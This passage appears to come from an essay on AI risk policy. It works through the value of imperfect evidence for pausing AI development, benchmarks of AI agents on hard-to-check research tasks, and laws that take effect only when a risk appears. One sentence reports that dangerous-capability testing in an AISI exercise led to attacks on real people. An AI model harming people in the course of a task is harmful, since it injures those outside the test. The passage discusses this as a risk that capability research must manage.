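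Imperfect evidence can still be useful. Suppose a test misses one in ten cases where dangerous AI is possible and raises a false alarm in one in 20 cases where it isn't. If 100 out of 10,000 cases are dangerous, the test catches 90 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of alarms are correct. But pausing only after an alarm still gains about 3.5 million lives on average, three-quarters of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring.

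A sceptic who thinks the chance is only 0.1% would not pause without evidence, but by that estimate, finding out for certain would still save about 400,000 lives on average. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, and who therefore disagree about the pause, should both want to pay for the research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, accordingly makes reducing uncertainty a top policy goal.

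We won't learn much from more results in mathematics, for the reasons that apply to any long series of similar successes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to test AI agents regularly on long, messy tasks where success is hard to check, including open-ended AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on tasks that a program can mark. In their first test of research ability, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. One failure is weak evidence of a lasting limit, but repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the gap was closing.

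Such research has its own risks. Looking for dangerous abilities can mean building a system that has them, and in AISI's July exercise the test led to attacks on real people. The results may also come too late if a new method advances as suddenly as Byrnes expects.

Governments can save some time by deciding in advance how they would respond. Hickman thinks forecasting is valuable in large part because it helps people identify the events that would come before a catastrophe and agree on red lines. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with her about the probabilities, also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. A legislature could, for instance, pass a law now that would restrict the largest training runs only if AI agents start to produce research that independent experts accept. If neural networks have a limit that prevents this, the restriction would never take effect and the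 law would have almost no downside.
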